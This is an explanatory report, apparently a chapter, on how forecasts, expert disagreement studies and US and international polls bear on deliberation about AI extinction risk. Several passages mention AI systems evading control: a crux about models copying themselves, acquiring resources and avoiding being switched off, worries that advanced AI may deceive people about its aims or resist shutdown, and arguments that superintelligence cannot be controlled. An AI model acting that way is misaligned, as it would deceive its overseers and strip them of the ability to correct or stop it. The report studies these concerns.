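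Developers can train AI forecasters on past events, which might help with the problem. They can give a system only the information available before some past date, ask it to predict what happened next and adjust it when it is wrong. In principle, they could train a model on nothing later than 1950 and score its forecasts for the following fifty years in an afternoon. In practice, it is hard to be sure that no later information has leaked in, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt several claims of superhuman accuracy. Even with better data, these tests couldn't show how well a system estimates the risk of extinction. Humanity survived every past period that we can use as a test, so a system that always put the chance of extinction at zero would get a perfect score on that question.

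Policy-makers also need to know what would happen if they acted, which is harder to predict. About a year before Alexander wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast may mislead. If a country pauses AI development only after a terrible accident, a forecaster will rightly associate pauses with danger, although the pause did not cause the danger. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI systems on a computer strategy game. In the game, unlike in the real world, they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This may at least show whether a system can distinguish causation from correlation.

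Human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so they may also underestimate the danger. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that instructing an AI system to assume rapid progress does not help, because the system raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow from that progress. Some people who fear a catastrophe think that advanced AI may deceive people about its aims, so they would have little reason to be reassured by an AI system's low estimate of the danger, even if it had predicted elections well.

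AI systems that make forecasts could be more useful if people who disagree about extinction first chose shorter-term questions that both sides consider relevant, such as whether a new safety rule will reduce the number of serious incidents within two years. A citizens' assembly could put hundreds of these questions to several systems for a few thousand dollars and get answers while it was still meeting. Later assemblies could check which forecasts had come true.

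People would still have to be willing to accept answers they dislike. Alexander supports a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with technical checks on data centres. Two AI forecasting systems put the chance of such a treaty at 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent, and Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at. That may well be correct, given how badly forecasters have done on AI, but anyone who dislikes a forecast about AI could say the same.

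## Studies of why experts disagree about AI risk

Residents who argue about a new bridge may be having several arguments at once. They may disagree about how many cars use the old bridge, how many will use it in twenty years, and whether a second bridge would relieve traffic or attract more of it. They may also mean different things by "congestion", or disagree about how much the park that the new road would cross matters. Counting cars can settle the first dispute, but the others need time, studies of other towns, a clearer definition or a vote.

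Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, sort the premises of arguments about AI into the same five kinds: facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. They think evidence can narrow disputes about forecasts and research can narrow disputes about causes, while people who differ over definitions have to clarify their terms and people who differ over values have to negotiate. More safety research will not bring the experts on AI together if their values divide them, and if they disagree about causes, a compromise may be wrong.

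### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the 2022 persuasion tournament complained that the two sides had hardly engaged with each other, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, had recommended or approved the concerned participants.

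The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked on it for 31 hours. Participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

The participants were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse so complete that, for at least a million years, there were fewer than a million people or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, so those three changes can't be attributed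 to the sceptics.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main problem. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. The sceptics argued that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned group pointed to rapid progress, the lack of any known way to make advanced AI reliably share human aims, and competition that makes developers careless. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and it is easier to recite an argument than to appreciate why others find it convincing. Clearer explanation alone is unlikely to produce agreement among ministers, since few of them will ever spend 80 hours on this question.

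It is not unusual for scholars to keep their views after an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34 per cent reported some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run a study together and look at the result, but nobody can test a prediction of catastrophe in 2100 that way.

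### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers therefore looked for cruxes that people could observe by 2030. They came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four.

A useful crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. Participants gave the probability *c* that an event would happen and their estimate of catastrophe if it did, *p*₁. The organisers could then work out the estimate if it did not happen, *p*₀, because a consistent person's estimate today, *p*, is the average of the two:

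$$p=c\,p_1+(1-c)\,p_0$$

This equation limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think they have more than a one in ten chance of learning something by 2030 that would raise their estimate to 1 per cent.

The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the outside world. The estimates of one typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, illustrate how this crux worked.

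| | Blake | Yael | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, estimate today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the evaluators found the abilities, the gap would widen, because Yael would be more alarmed and Blake would hardly react. If they didn't, it would narrow. Rosenberg and colleagues blended the pair's two probabilities into a 22.2 per cent chance of a finding, which makes the expected gap

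$$0.222\times 30.3+0.778\times 19.2\approx 21.7$$

That is one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues scored cruxes on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5 per cent of the gap.

The same arithmetic explains why even the best crux reduced the expected gap by only one point. Blake's and Yael's current estimates already average over both outcomes, so if they had agreed on the chance of a finding, the expected gap would have stayed at exactly 22.7 points. It shrinks only because Yael puts the chance of a finding above the blended figure. A question with a low score can therefore still be useful. The median sceptic saw only a 1 per cent chance that evaluators would find these abilities, but would become ten times as worried if they did. Governments could still agree in advance to treat such a finding as an alarm.

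Several popular topics were poor cruxes. The median member of each group did not change their estimate based on whether the American economy grew by 4 per cent a year or whether the government required tests before release. Progress in mathematics made little difference. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and about 24 per cent if it did not, while the sceptics' estimates were 0.12 and 0.10 per cent. So the proofs of autumn 2026 have probably not brought the groups much closer.

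Each group expected to learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. For sceptics, these people were superforecasters; for the concerned group, they were five well-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. If three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mainly treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible, but it means that the opinions within each group aren't independent evidence.

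The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad within the next thousand years. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly these changes would come and what people would do in the meantime.

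The two groups' forecasts rested on different habits of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. These habits are neither facts nor values in the ordinary sense, and no test before 2030 would show which one suits this problem.

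The study can't show how common either view is, because the organisers chose participants for their opposing views. The two groups also agree more than their labels suggest. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period this century was 1 per cent, and one sceptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The concerned group's median estimate was 32 per cent.

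### Arguments from a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing anyone together. They used the first 493 episodes (April 2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the guest's argument needed.

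The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different guest gives 9,182 pairs. The models judged 82.0 per cent of these pairs contradictory, compared with only 36.9 per cent of pairs about AI's effect on jobs. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk therefore really disagree more often than they talk past each other.

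The models then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled everything else. The table compares what the speakers talked about with what divided them.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Causal beliefs and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, and values for about a ninth.

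Koçak and colleagues illustrate the method with Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control. LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He expects people to have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and he thinks these assistants will block the manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures and that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

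Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, even as it kept changing itself. No complex program has ever stayed free of bugs. People recover from ordinary security failures, but they could not recover from extinction.

Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but the models identified three root disagreements between them. The first concerns a forecast of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is the causal question of whether many good AI systems could make a failure by a bad one recoverable. The third, which the models classified as factual, is whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to dangers that allow no recovery.

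Researchers can make some progress on the forecast by watching how quickly AI improves, and on the causal question by testing whether defensive systems stop attacks. The "factual" premise is harder to test, because every past case comes from a world that recovered. It also looks at least partly causal, which shows how much the percentages depend on how someone chose to classify a premise.

The comparison may also understate the role of values. LeCun says the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Someone could believe both, as most people do about air travel. Whether an imperfect guarantee is good enough depends on how much danger a person will accept for the benefits. Even two people who both abhor extinction can disagree about that because their values differ.

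Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method might miss unspoken values. They reply that the models recovered such premises (42.5 per cent of the value premises were implicit) and that the adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict. The second reply is weaker than it looks because participants in that project forecast whether a particular event would happen, and values have little bearing on such a forecast. Two people with the same forecast could still disagree about a ban because their values differ.

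One podcast is also a narrow sample. Its host chooses the guests, many of them are not specialists in AI risk, and most of the paired speakers never had a chance to answer each other. The extraction seems sound, since two human reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196. But deciding which disagreement underlies the others takes more judgement than extracting a premise, so the exact shares are less reliable than the broad pattern.

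### Where 272 experts converged

In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Between rounds, they read anonymous comments from the group rather than arguing directly.

The experts largely agreed about who is vulnerable and who should act. For nearly every risk they judged users and the wider public most vulnerable, and they held the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study counted a rating as consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 per cent were on the median. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent of ratings met this standard, compared with 14 per cent where it was "moderately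 vulnerable". Part of that difference may come from the scale, because experts could not give a rating above "extremely vulnerable" even if they wanted to.

The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. Their estimates differed more for risks with no past cases to draw on, such as a powerful AI system pursuing the wrong goals, than for risks with a record, such as cybercrime. They also didn't share one main worry. When each expert chose three top concerns, the most common choice, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of lists.

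The role of values became clearer when the experts discussed responsibility. They disagreed, for instance, about the responsibility of companies that supply computing power. Better data might show how exposed these companies are to a risk, but not whether they should be held responsible for harm that other firms' AI systems cause. The podcast study's finding about values may therefore apply to disagreements about what AI will do, but not to disagreements about what anyone should do about it.

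The panel's agreement is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and each panelist rated the severity of risks only in their own field. The study recommends adversarial collaboration for the remaining disagreements, but the 2023 project gives little reason to expect collaboration would end them.

### Attempts to state common ground

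The International AI Safety Report avoids much of this difficulty because its contributors don't have to agree about the danger. Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the main task of the 2025 edition's 96 authors was to gather the evidence and identify existing agreement. A worried researcher and a sceptic can both accept an accurate description of their dispute. This helps inform policymakers but leaves them to decide what to do.

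Experts sometimes agreed on how to measure a risk. They broadly supported judging the open release of AI models by its "marginal" risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people could already do, but they disagreed about how large that danger was.

In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement from two opposing camps, in the magazine Asterisk. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Before writing the statement, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

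They listed eleven points of agreement. Both camps accepted that AI would not be a normal technology if "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything the best people can, arrived within a decade. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also thought a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous, and they wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government.

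They remained far apart on what comes later. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, because they think AI systems have to learn from slow contact with the real world. On the *AI 2027* side, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without solving alignment. Both disputes are about causes and forecasts, as we would expect from the podcast study.

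Experts who disagree about AI risk can still share a mistaken forecast. In the Asterisk statement, both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Ten months after the statement, AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which makes that expectation look far too cautious. The policies both camps agreed on may hold up better because they depend less on the pace of progress.

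Broader statements are easier to accept but resolve fewer disagreements. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity needs a way to live with AI that leaves people with meaningful agency, and that it needs enough international stability to bring this about. Both camps could endorse those aims and still disagree about whether to slow development.

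### Is climate science a good model?

Bommasani thinks summarising the evidence is not enough, and wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to help researchers form a consensus. More than 16,000 people attended its 2024 meeting. The proposal includes a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors to balance disciplines and regions. The authors reach conclusions by discussion, not by vote, and outsiders review the drafts. Where they can't agree, the authors express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities and may describe alternative interpretations. Governments then go through the summary line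 by line, but scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

Some of this would suit AI well, especially the open record of dissent. Bommasani also suggests starting with narrow technical questions, such as which safety tests are reliable and which measurements should determine whether a law applies to a model. Researchers can test the answers, and lawmakers need them.

The comparison with climate science is much weaker for catastrophic AI risks. Climate scientists disagree about how strongly the planet will warm, but they agree on the basic physics and have long temperature records. AI researchers disagree most about how AI could cause a catastrophe. The IPCC has also produced six main assessments in 37 years, while AI capabilities can change substantially in months.

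More seriously, a search for consensus can hide extreme risks. Bommasani acknowledges critics who say that the IPCC concentrates on expected outcomes, where scientists can agree on numbers, and so plays down worse possibilities. The IPCC uses "unlikely" for any probability up to 33 per cent. Experts who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and experts who put it at 0.12 per cent could therefore all sign a statement calling it unlikely, even though those estimates led to opposite policies in the earlier example of a government considering a delay. On this question, honest minority reports from both groups would be more useful than a statement that everyone can sign.

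### Financial interest

Money might explain some of the disagreement, but these studies give only indirect evidence. Nine of the eleven sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were superforecasters, who as a group have no obvious stake in AI companies, so industry pay can't fully explain scepticism. A grant-maker that supports work on AI risk helped to choose the concerned participants. That is a reason to look for worried experts with other sources of income, though it doesn't make the participants' estimates wrong.

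The finding that experts disagree about causes and forecasts does not rule out financial bias, because Koçak and colleagues examined what speakers argued, not why they believed it. When there is little evidence, people whose income depends on AI companies or safety grants may sincerely believe what suits them, and would still describe their disagreement as being about causes.

Financial incentives can also divide people who agree about the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer who slows down to improve safety bears the cost alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Two executives could therefore agree on the risk of catastrophe, yet each oppose a rule that applied only to their own company.

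Financial conflicts of interest are an awkward problem for NeurIPS, which depends heavily on the AI industry for funding and has many industry employees among its leaders and participants. Bommasani would manage them much as the conference does in peer review. A reviewer can step aside from one paper, but if everyone with a financial interest stepped aside from AI policy, the discussion would lose much of the relevant expertise. The IPCC requires its authors to declare their interests, and NeurIPS could go further by publishing its survey results separately for industry employees, researchers with safety grants and people with neither. If the three groups gave similar answers about causes, money would be a less likely explanation for the dispute.

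## Opinion surveys: what the public thinks and how far parties divide

Few people will read the experts' arguments about AI, but in a democracy voters choose the governments that have to respond to those arguments. If supporters of rival parties move towards opposite views of the danger (issue polarisation), people can side with their party instead of studying the question, which makes deliberation harder. Most of the evidence on whether this is happening comes from the United States, where AI was an issue in the November 2026 midterm elections.

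### How the parties changed places

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked American adults how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) reports these percentages for "more concerned than excited", counting independents with the party they lean towards:

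| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Concern about AI jumped in both parties between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The national figure has hardly changed since, because rising concern among Democrats has offset falling concern among Republicans. The two parties were equally concerned in June 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), based on a survey of 5,023 adults. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of being selected.

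The change since 2023 came mainly from the two ends of the political spectrum. Among liberal Democrats, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 45 to 63 per cent. Among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties did not change significantly.

Party cues would explain this pattern well. People with strong political views usually follow politics more closely than moderates do, so they learn sooner where their leaders stand. Donald Trump embraced AI after returning to the White House in January 2025, and Axios (2026) suggested this might be reassuring some Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar shift in a separate series of polls on company reputations. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies roughly the same way in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans had warmed to them and Democrats had turned against them.

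Some of the evidence fits poorly with the explanation that Republicans are simply adopting Trump's opinions. Republican concern fell by ten points after 2023, but four of those points came by 2024, before he was back in office. Trump has also dismissed the fear that AI will destroy jobs, yet the share of Republicans who expect job losses fell only from 70 per cent in 2024 to 68 per cent in 2026. Among Democrats it rose from 58 to 75 per cent.

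There are other possible causes. Younger voters lean to the left, and Axios suggested that their worries about entry-level jobs account for part of the shift. Politicians may also be following their voters. Some people may have changed party without changing their opinion of AI. If a worried Republican becomes a Democrat, concern falls among Republicans and rises among Democrats. A series of polls can't separate these causes. To do that, researchers need experiments in which they show a party cue to a randomly chosen group and not to others.

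The question also doesn't measure concern about catastrophe. Someone may be concerned about AI in daily life because of chatbots in schools, without ever having thought about extinction.

### What both parties want

Democrats and Republicans largely agree that AI should stay under human control. In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked Americans what the government's priorities for AI should be. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and Republicans, thought it extremely or very important to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. Only about half attached the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

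In the same poll, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats thought it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The gap was much smaller in a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, in which 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, as Trump spoke out against people who warn of disaster. But the polls came from different organisations with different samples, and only a repeat by the same pollster could show how much opinion moved.

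In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten preferred developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, over advancing rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 80 per cent of voters thought regulation should put protecting the public interest before promoting innovation, with little difference between Democrats (83 per cent) and Republicans (77 per cent). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from June and July, found that majorities of both Democrats (80 per cent) and Republicans (58 per cent) thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

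Goals such as human control and the public interest are easy to support, since hardly anyone campaigns against them. Agreement on them may mean as little as the promise to "ensure responsible AI" that Stix and Maas warned about. But the parties disagree on some questions about how to pursue these goals. In the May Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

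Democrats and Republicans can still agree on a concrete proposal. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of Democrats and 81 per cent of Republicans favoured an international treaty to ban AI weapons that fire without a direct human command. Many Republicans who dislike international coordination in general apparently make an exception for this danger. That is somewhat encouraging for people who hope to build agreement policy by policy.

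### When caution has a price

Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce the risk.

Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,064 adults by the research firm Public First. It ran from 13 to 15 September, just after current and former Anthropic employees publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Seventeen per cent of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent of those who voted for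 Trump saw at least a moderate risk.

Forty-eight per cent of respondents wanted to pause AI development, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58 to 28 per cent, while Trump voters were almost evenly split (44 to 40). A majority of Trump voters see a serious danger, yet many of them would still continue development. These views can be consistent, because someone who thinks a rival would build the same dangerous system anyway, with less care, has a reason to oppose a pause by one country alone.

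The answers also depend on how pollsters describe the tradeoff. Fox's December question also mentioned China, but only two in ten voters chose speed. Fox presented staying ahead as the benefit of going fast, whereas Politico presented falling behind as the result of going slowly, and people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

The answer options also affect the results. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 30 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Politico's poll had no option for slowing down without a halt, so respondents had to choose a pause, continued development or "don't know". A campaigner could truthfully report that 77 per cent of Americans want to stop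 or slow AI, and an opponent could truthfully report that fewer than half want a pause.

### Which party do voters trust?

Polls have disagreed about which party Americans trust more on AI. In an April Fox News poll, 51 per cent of voters thought the Democrats would handle it better and 46 per cent the Republicans (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In September, a New York Times/Siena poll put the Republicans ahead by 42 to 40 per cent (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for the Democrats among likely voters.

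Chance explains part of this. Pollsters usually publish the margin of error for a single percentage, but the margin for a lead is larger, because when one party gains a respondent the other often loses one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two parties' shares and *n* is the number of respondents, the 95 per cent margin for the lead in a simple random sample is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}}$$

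In the Fox poll of 1,001 voters, the margin of error on a party's lead is about 6 points, twice the published 3. The Democrats' 5-point lead could therefore be due to chance in which voters were sampled. The Republicans' 2-point lead in September was also within the margin.

Many people trust neither party on AI, and some polls give them little chance to say so. In the Fox poll, 97 per cent of voters named one of the two. An NBC News poll in March offered more choices, and Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that 20 per cent chose the Republicans, 19 per cent the Democrats, 33 per cent neither and 24 per cent said they were about the same. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI. Even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half thought their own party was better equipped. Undecided people who have to name a party probably choose the one they like in general.

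This is good news for deliberation for now, because a voter who trusts neither party on AI has no obvious cue to follow. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, finds the lack of partisan division on AI "particularly striking" when Americans are divided on almost everything else, and thinks the public is waiting to see what politicians will do. That wait could end quickly if the parties took clear and opposite positions. According to Rothschild, they had not done so as of September. Trump wanted to go as fast as possible, other Republicans were more cautious, and the Democrats had no common plan.

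### Surveys outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than most people elsewhere. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries and found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34 per cent across the countries and 16 per cent in South Korea. The samples were designed to represent each country's adults, but the survey did not include China.

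In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 per cent of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. People may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The question was also about products and services, so someone who likes AI translation could agree and still fear superintelligence. The result is reasonable evidence that well-off Chinese city dwellers like using AI, but very weak evidence of what China's 1.4 billion people think about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

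The Global Dialogues series covers more countries but surveys far fewer people. For the ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about AI, questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. It recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and the group as a whole was unusually urban and comfortable with technology. The organisers say the series is not a nationally representative poll.

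The participants' answers are still interesting because technology enthusiasts might be expected to welcome rule by AI. Yet 65.8 per cent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than people. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, while 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. Almost half said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say was the belief that their view would change nothing, so they may see little reason to study AI policy.

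### Do people have opinions about AI?

People often answer survey questions they have never thought about. The political scientist Philip Converse showed this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides and back again on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, with no trend in either direction. Converse concluded that most of them had no real opinion and had answered almost at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions, which can produce different answers even from people with settled views.

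The best available test is fairly reassuring about whether people hold stable opinions on AI, even though the subject seems especially prone to non-attitudes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. Their two answers about AI's likely impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers and 0 no relation. The correlation was similar (0.66) for how often they had used AI in the past month, a question about behaviour rather than opinion. Converse's correlations on policy questions were mostly below 0.5, though he used a different measure and waited two years between interviews.

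Most people seem to have a real, if general, feeling about whether AI is good or bad, but they are less sure about policy. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, 33 per cent said they weren't sure.

Real opinions can also be hard to interpret. In 2026, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), written for the magazine The Argument, describes a poll in which only 27 per cent of registered voters said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The Quinnipiac poll came after the September warnings and the other came before them, so the news may explain part of the difference. Most of it probably comes from the wording, since people can be concerned about something they think is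 unlikely.

Nobody knows what probability respondents have in mind when they choose "moderate risk". In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public's estimates of the probability of extinction depended heavily on the answer format, which suggests that many respondents have no particular number in mind.

Leaving out a middle option can change a result just as much. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten gave a similar answer about AI in general in a Gallup and Bentley University survey, but Gallup also lets people answer that the harm and the good are equal. Trends also differ between surveys. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, while the national figure in the Pew series barely changed.

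### Why so few people vote on it

In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but did not put it in their top two. Puck (2026), a news outlet, found in July that 4 per cent of voters named AI as the biggest or second biggest issue facing the country, compared with 45 per cent for the cost of living.

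Jain's headline concludes that these voters don't care. That may be true, but a poll would record the same answer from people who gave a dramatic answer without really believing it, or who feel helpless. A Minnesota truck driver, for example, told the Associated Press that he worried about losing his job to AI, mentioned the film *The Terminator*, and said there was nothing he could do to control it.

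Voters can rank AI low in a national poll and still care about it when it is on the ballot. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported that AI came last among the reasons people gave a Republican pollster for their vote in November, at 1 per cent. Yet the side that opposed data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on the same day. Big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own community, according to the exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). These results are consistent, because someone who voted mainly on the cost of living may also have opposed a data centre, especially if they blamed it for their electricity bill. But the local votes are weak evidence of what voters think about the risk of extinction. A town can reject a data centre because of noise and power prices, and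 the company can build it elsewhere.

### From opinion to judgement

The pollster Daniel Yankelovich argued in *Coming to Public Judgment* (1991) that an opinion becomes a judgement when people have faced its consequences and accept them. By that standard, the wish to keep AI under human control is still mostly an opinion. Eight in ten Americans support human control when pollsters mention no downside, but support weakens when they mention falling behind.

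Many respondents also lack basic facts. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of American adults accurately assessed AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer accurately assessed its ability to prevent people from shutting it down. These results call for some caution because the institute campaigns against superintelligence and decided which answers were accurate. The survey also found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to do significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards", but that wording invites agreement.

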